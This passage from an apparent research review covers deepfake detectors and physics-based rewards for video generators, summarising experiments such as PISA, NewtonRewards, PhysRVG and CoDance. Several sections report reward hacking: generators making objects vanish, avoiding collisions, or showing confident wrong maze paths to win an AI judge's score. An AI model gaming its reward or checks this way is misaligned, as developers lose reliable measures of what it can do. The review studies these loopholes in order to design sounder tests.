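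A detector can also flag genuine behavior as fake because of what it has learned. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) ran a leading deepfake detector, DFD-FCG, on a real video of a conversation, with its threshold set to flag 5 percent of the real videos in a standard collection. The false alarms came mostly when the person was silent and the mouth barely moved, and largely vanished during speech. DFD-FCG analyzes only the picture, but a system that compares lips with speech may have a similar problem, because it has nothing to compare when a person is silent.

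Some newer systems take ordinary editing into account. In *WeVisForensics* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), one AI model chooses which specialized inspectors to use, up to four times per clip, to check appearance, physics, common sense, lettering and speech. Under the system's instructions, cuts, motion blur and compression are not suspicious by themselves, and the system must rule out dubbing and voice-over when a voice doesn't fit a face. An inspector can return "inconclusive" when the clip does not show enough.

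WeVisForensics averaged 95.2 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for PIVOT, but it was tested on different clips, was trained on many examples of generated video, and uses physical errors as only part of its evidence. The comparison suggests that visible flaws and familiar traces still reveal more generated clips than physical errors do, but it does not show which kind of evidence will remain useful longer.

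### Motion statistics and provenance labels

Physical evidence can also take the form of statistics instead of laws. He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPhys*, released in August 2026, follow points in the picture and ignore sound. For each point, their software measures how sharply the path bends, how quickly its direction changes and how abruptly its acceleration changes. The last quantity, called jerk, is calculated from four successive positions:

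jerk = p₄ − 3p₃ + 3p₂ − p₁.

MotionPhys summarizes each clip in 504 numbers, and a classifier learns from labeled examples how these numbers differ between real and generated footage. It does not test whether a ball in free flight, filmed from the side by a fixed camera, has zero jerk, as it should because its acceleration is constant.

MotionPhys correctly classified 84.2 percent of the real clips and 72.8 percent of the generated ones in a collection called GenBuster++, or 78.5 percent overall. He and colleagues also trained it on clips from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested it on clips from others. The average AUC was 84.8, but it ranged from 99.5 for VideoCrafter to 60.2 for Wan 2.1, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

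MotionPhys flags about 16 percent of real clips, compared with PIVOT's 23 percent, but the clips differ too much for a fair comparison. PIVOT's verdicts are easier to check because each includes a law, a moment and the measurements, so an analyst can look at the clip and see whether the ball rose higher. MotionPhys can only flag motion as unusual, and it does not account for depth or contact between objects.

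If the real and generated clips differ in length, the classifier could also use that difference to tell them apart, much as earlier detectors used silence. The software takes 48 frames from every video, so the frames of a 15-second clip are three times as far apart as those of a 5-second clip. The same smooth motion then has about 27 times as much measured jerk in the longer clip.

Provenance labels record where a file came from, for example through a signed note from the camera or a hidden mark that the generator adds. A reliable label identifies a generated clip even if its sound, shadows and motion are perfect, so labels remain useful as generators improve. But many genuine recordings and many generated clips carry no label, so a missing label is weak evidence either way. A label also does not show whether the model that made the clip tracked cause and effect in the scene.

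## What happens when the check is used to train the model

A detector like PIVOT evaluates a clip that already exists. A developer can also take the same kind of measurement while the model generates a clip or trains, and optimize for the score. If rewarding a few physical relations also improves others, the model is learning to simulate physics. If only the rewarded relations improve, a developer can train the model to pass the check one relation at a time, and the check loses its value as a test, as Goodhart's law predicts.

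### Ways to feed a score back

The simplest method, best-of-N, generates N clips from the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The model stays the same, but low-scoring clips become rare. If F is the share of the model's clips that score below a given clip, selection weights that clip's probability by F^(N−1). With N = 16, a median clip (F = 0.5) gets about 1/33,000 the weight of the best clip.

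Steering works during generation. At each denoising step, software estimates the finished clip, scores the estimate and calculates which small change would raise the score. It makes part of that change before the next step. Steering also leaves the model unchanged.

Training on the score does change the model. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for video, the model generates a group of clips from one prompt, and each clip gets

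advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then makes clips with a positive advantage more likely. If software can calculate how each pixel affects the score, developers can also adjust the network directly to raise the score. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), the rewards come from several sources, including quantities measured in the clip and AI models trained to judge physics.

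### Picking the best of 16 clips

In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used V-JEPA 2's prediction error to score generated videos. For each Physics-IQ scene, they generated 16 clips and kept the one with the lowest error. The Physics-IQ score rose from 29.8 to 36.6 for the open generator MAGI-1, from 38.3 to 44.4 for Wan 2.2 and from 42.3 to 46.4 for Sora 2. Steering alone changed scores by 0.2 points or less and took about five times as long as ordinary generation.

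Physics-IQ compares clips with recordings and does not use V-JEPA 2, so this gain carried over from one measure to another. The gain also shows that the generators could already make better clips than they usually do. On a second benchmark, where the prompt is only text, the results were mixed. Selection raised Wan 2.2's physics pass rate from 13.9 to 21.8 percent for contact between solids, but lowered it from 17.8 to 15.9 percent for solids with fluids. For MAGI-1, the physics pass rate rose from 25.0 to 32.8 percent, but the share of clips that matched their prompts fell from 54.4 to 45.3 percent. An AI judge gave these ratings, and human raters noticed no drop in how well MAGI-1's clips matched their prompts.

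### Steering the sound of a source that moves away

Li and colleagues, who built AcoustiTrace, steered sound with one of their own measurements. They used 126 videos by LTX-2.3 in which a sound source moves away from the camera. Keeping the model, prompt and picture fixed, they generated each soundtrack again, once normally and once with steering, from the same random seed. At each of the eight denoising steps, steering reduced the error

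Σ [log(e_i / e_j) − log(d_j / d_i)]²,

where e is the strength of the sound at two moments i and j, and d is the distance to the source, which software estimates from the video. A source that moves from 5 metres to 10 should sound half as strong, which makes both logarithms 0.69. If the sound weakens by only a quarter, the first is 0.29, and steering makes the later sound quieter relative to the earlier one.

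| Average over 126 videos | Original sound | New sound, not steered | New sound, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the expected fall in loudness (R², 1 is perfect) | 0.816 | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Rank correlation of distance and loudness (−1 is perfect) | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Match between sound and prompt (CLAP) | 0.103 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| Predicted production quality | 6.03 | 6.11 | 5.88 |

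The steered sound fit better than the unsteered sound in 101 of 126 videos (80.16 percent). That comparison overstates the benefit of steering, because regenerating the sound without steering made it fit worse than the original soundtrack. Compared with the original, steering improved the fit by only 0.04.

Besides the distance relation, Li and colleagues checked the match to the prompt, overall loudness, clipping and predicted quality. Loudness and clipping did not change significantly, and quality dropped slightly. Li and colleagues did not report the other seven AcoustiTrace relations for the steered sound, so the experiment does not show whether attack, decay or echo improved or worsened.

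Some clips may have gotten worse, because the formula assumes open air and breaks down in an echoing room. Steering an indoor clip toward the open-air rule would raise its score but make its sound less correct.

The steered clips also pass the check, even though the model hasn't learned anything. Software uses the picture to work out the distance and steers the sound to the right level. With steering switched off, LTX-2.3 produces the same sounds as before.

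### Training on falling objects

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained the open generator Open-Sora on a single task, which was to show an object falling, given a picture of it in midair. They first trained it on 5,000 simulated two-second clips, then trained it further with one of three rewards. The rewards compared each generated clip with the simulator's version by the object's outline, the movement between frames, or estimated depth.

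The tests used 361 real drops, filmed with the object hanging from an invisible wire in the first frame, and simulated drops with new objects and backgrounds. In the table, position error is the average distance between the object's center in the generated clip and its true position. Overlap measures how well the object's generated and true outlines match.

| Version of Open-Sora | Position error, real drops | Overlap, real drops | Position error, new simulated objects | Overlap, new simulated objects |
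|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| After 5,000 simulated clips | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Then outline reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| Then movement reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Then depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

Most of the improvement came from the simulated examples, and it carried over to real footage. On the same real drops, Sora had a position error of 0.174 and Kling 1.5 had an error of 0.155. Each reward mostly improved the measure it was based on, sometimes while making others worse. With new simulated objects, the movement reward brought the object closer to its true path but cut the overlap almost in half. The researchers present this as flexibility, since a developer can choose which aspect to improve, but a better score on one measure can also hide a worse score on another.

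The gains weakened outside the training range. The training covered drops of 0.5 to 1.5 metres at distances of 1 to 3 metres. When the height rose to 2.5 metres and the distance to 5 metres, the error in landing time roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, or about three frames.

Another test examined whether a model generates the right spread of outcomes. A small object close to the camera and a large one far away can look identical in a single picture, but the far one has farther to fall and lands later. The researchers trained a model on deliberately ambiguous scenes, then generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. Individual falls were consistent with some real height and distance, but the landing times had the wrong distribution for all 50 pictures. With 128 clips, the statistical test is sensitive enough to detect a gap of about 13 percentage points in the cumulative distribution.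 A robot that used such a model to plan would misjudge how likely each landing time is, and no check on a single clip could detect that error.

### Scoring well by making things disappear

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, rewarded a law directly. Their method, NewtonRewards, covers free fall, two kinds of throw, and sliding up or down a ramp. In all of these the acceleration is constant, so three successive velocities satisfy

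v₃ − 2v₂ + v₁ = 0.

A ball that moves 4, 5 and then 6 pixels in successive frames passes the check, since 6 − 2 × 5 + 4 = 0. A ball that doesn't move also passes, as does an empty frame. When the researchers trained Open-Sora on this rule alone, objects vanished from the clips.

To prevent this, they added a second reward, which compares the appearance of each generated clip with that of a simulated one. They call it mass conservation, though it doesn't measure weight. The changes below are relative to the same model before reward training.

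| Reward | Position error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration and appearance | −12.4% | −8.5% |
| Constant acceleration only | −3.9% | −23.8% |
| Appearance only | +1.0% | +0.2% |

The version that made objects vanish had by far the lowest acceleration error, so a developer who looked only at that number would have chosen the worse model. Even with the full method, an apple that accelerates steadily upward satisfies the velocity rule, because the rule doesn't specify gravity.

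The gains extended past the training range. With higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction, the full method lowered position error by 7 percent and acceleration error by 16 percent. Acceleration error was still 5.16, compared with 3.04 under familiar conditions. All five motions were in the training set, so the study doesn't show whether the model improved on others. The rewarded rule would be wrong for a pendulum, because its acceleration keeps changing.

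Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, found a different loophole. When they rewarded a model for keeping objects close to their paths in real videos, it began to generate more simple straight motion and fewer collisions. They then gave extra weight to the frames around each collision. On their own benchmark, the final model's average path error was 15.0, compared with 113.4 for MAGI-1, the only other model in the comparison that was given several opening frames.

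In a later outside test, Li and colleagues' PhysResponse, PhysRVG's objects barely moved and the model failed every pair of tipping-point outcomes. The test may be somewhat unfair to PhysRVG, because the model learned to continue a video from five frames, and a single picture does not show how fast anything is moving.

Generators can exploit trained judges too. *Wan-R1* (2026) used an AI model to reward videos that solve a maze, and reports that the generator learned to get high scores by showing a figure moving confidently along a wrong path. In *CoRe* (2026), the judge was trained on pairs of clips in which one was preferred. Over 1,000 training steps, the average score it gave rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of how much the videos moved fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, it rated generated clips above real ones.

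### Evidence that gains can spread

The best evidence for the optimists comes from *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, November 2026). Their system, CoDance, adapts NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano so that a language model describes what should happen in the scene and a generator turns the description into video. The researchers trained both parts on rewards adapted from Physics-IQ Verified, together with a comparison of how tracked points move relative to each other.

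| Test | Cosmos 3 Nano | After training on examples | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ Verified | 34.8 | 37.6 | 48.3 |
| AI judge left out of the reward | 31.7 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Robot videos (RBench) | 58.7 | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Success at two robot tasks | 14.0% | 22.5% | 41.5% |

The 13.5-point gain on Physics-IQ Verified is larger than the difference between two published scores for the untrained model, one of which is the 29.1 reported by the benchmark's auditors. But this row is the least informative, because the reward included the benchmark's own measures. The judge in the second row is only partly independent, because it also rates how well a clip follows the reference recording.

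The robot tasks are the most independent test. A controller used the video model's internal features to adjust a bottle or ring a bell in simulation, and memorizing particular reference videos would not help much with that. Each task had 100 trials from only ten starting conditions, so the percentages are rough. The training data also included robot videos, though none from the simulator used for these tasks.

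Much of the gain seems to come from the language model. Reward training raised the Physics-IQ Verified score from 37.6 to 39.3 when it changed only the generator, to 42.0 when it changed only the language model, and to 48.3 when it changed both. The system may be using physics the language model had already learned. If so, it is still a better predictor, but its higher score is weaker evidence that generating video teaches physics.

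Other physics training produced uneven gains. PhysResponse compared three models trained for better physics with their base models. PhysRVG improved on friction but got worse on gravity and speed, VideoGPA improved on gravity and friction but got worse on speed, and PhysAlign improved mainly on speed. The PhysResponse team also did its own training on simulated examples, without a reward, and the gains carried over to new kinds of interaction, real videos and an outside benchmark.

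The gains usually carry over to new objects and backgrounds, less reliably to new speeds and heights, and sometimes to new kinds of interaction. Memorizing test answers would not produce this much generalization. But no study showed that rewarding one physical law improved an unrelated one. The training studies also did not measure sound, so nobody has tested the optimists' prediction that a better estimate of a ball's speed should also improve the sound of its impact.

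A trained model can therefore pass one check after another without simulating the scene, so a good score on a relation that was in the reward is weak evidence that it does. These studies don't show what larger training runs could achieve, since most of them rewarded only a few kinds of motion in small models.

### Testing what the training left out

The most direct remedy is to reward some relations and test others. *EgoForge* (2026), which describes a generator of first-person video, gives a modest example. It reports that four measures left out of the reward all improved, as did human ratings. It also checked for a loophole by scoring a still image of the goal, which earned 0.82 for resembling the goal but only 0.44 overall, below the typical generated clip's 0.68. The four measures compare appearance and motion, so they don't test whether the gain extends to another physical law.

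Outside tests have already exposed problems, as PhysResponse did with PhysRVG. The Last Exam of Gao and colleagues could test more broadly, because its 40 tasks also cover magnets, sandpiles, melting and surface tension. A developer could reward a model for realistic falling and rolling, then test it on the other tasks. VBVR's extra training came with better optics and slightly worse mechanics, which suggests that such tests would find uneven gains. A developer could also reward only the video of a bouncing ball, then check whether the loudness of the impact sounds and the intervals between them improve. No published experiment has done this.

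New recordings ensure that a model hasn't already seen the answer, but they may still be a weak test. In Li and colleagues' PISA experiments, the model's position error was no higher with new objects and backgrounds (0.028) than with familiar ones (0.036). New heights and distances caused the landing errors. A new test should therefore change the quantities that determine the outcome, such as height and distance, and not just the objects and backgrounds.

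Software can produce such tests without a camera. *PHYSWEEP* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) renders scenes such as a thrown ball or a swinging pendulum and varies gravity, bounciness and four other quantities, including values rare in ordinary footage. Khanbayov and Kurban decided in advance which results would count for or against each hypothesis. On simulated video, their software recovered the requested gravity almost exactly. In videos from the generator CogVideoX, gravity barely changed with the request but did vary with the random seed. DynamiCrafter made balls bounce with almost no loss of energy, however bouncy they were supposed to be, although the software could measure motion in only a quarter of its clips.

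A developer using best-of-N selection can generate 16 clips for each requested gravity and keep the closest one. If each seed has its own gravity, the chosen clips would appear to respond to the request even though the generator ignores it. To detect this, a tester needs the unselected clips, made with the same seeds for different requests. Khanbayov and Kurban tested frozen generators, so their result does not show whether training on a score would remove the dependence on the seed.

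Choosing the test after the clip is generated would stop a developer from steering generation toward that test or selecting clips that pass it. PIVOT already chooses its laws after the clip is generated, but Zheng and colleagues did not test whether a generator trained against it would still fail. None of these studies compares tests announced beforehand with tests chosen afterward, so there is no direct evidence that choosing them afterward works.

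A tester who keeps trying relations until one fails will reject good clips, so the tester should choose the number of relations before measuring anything.
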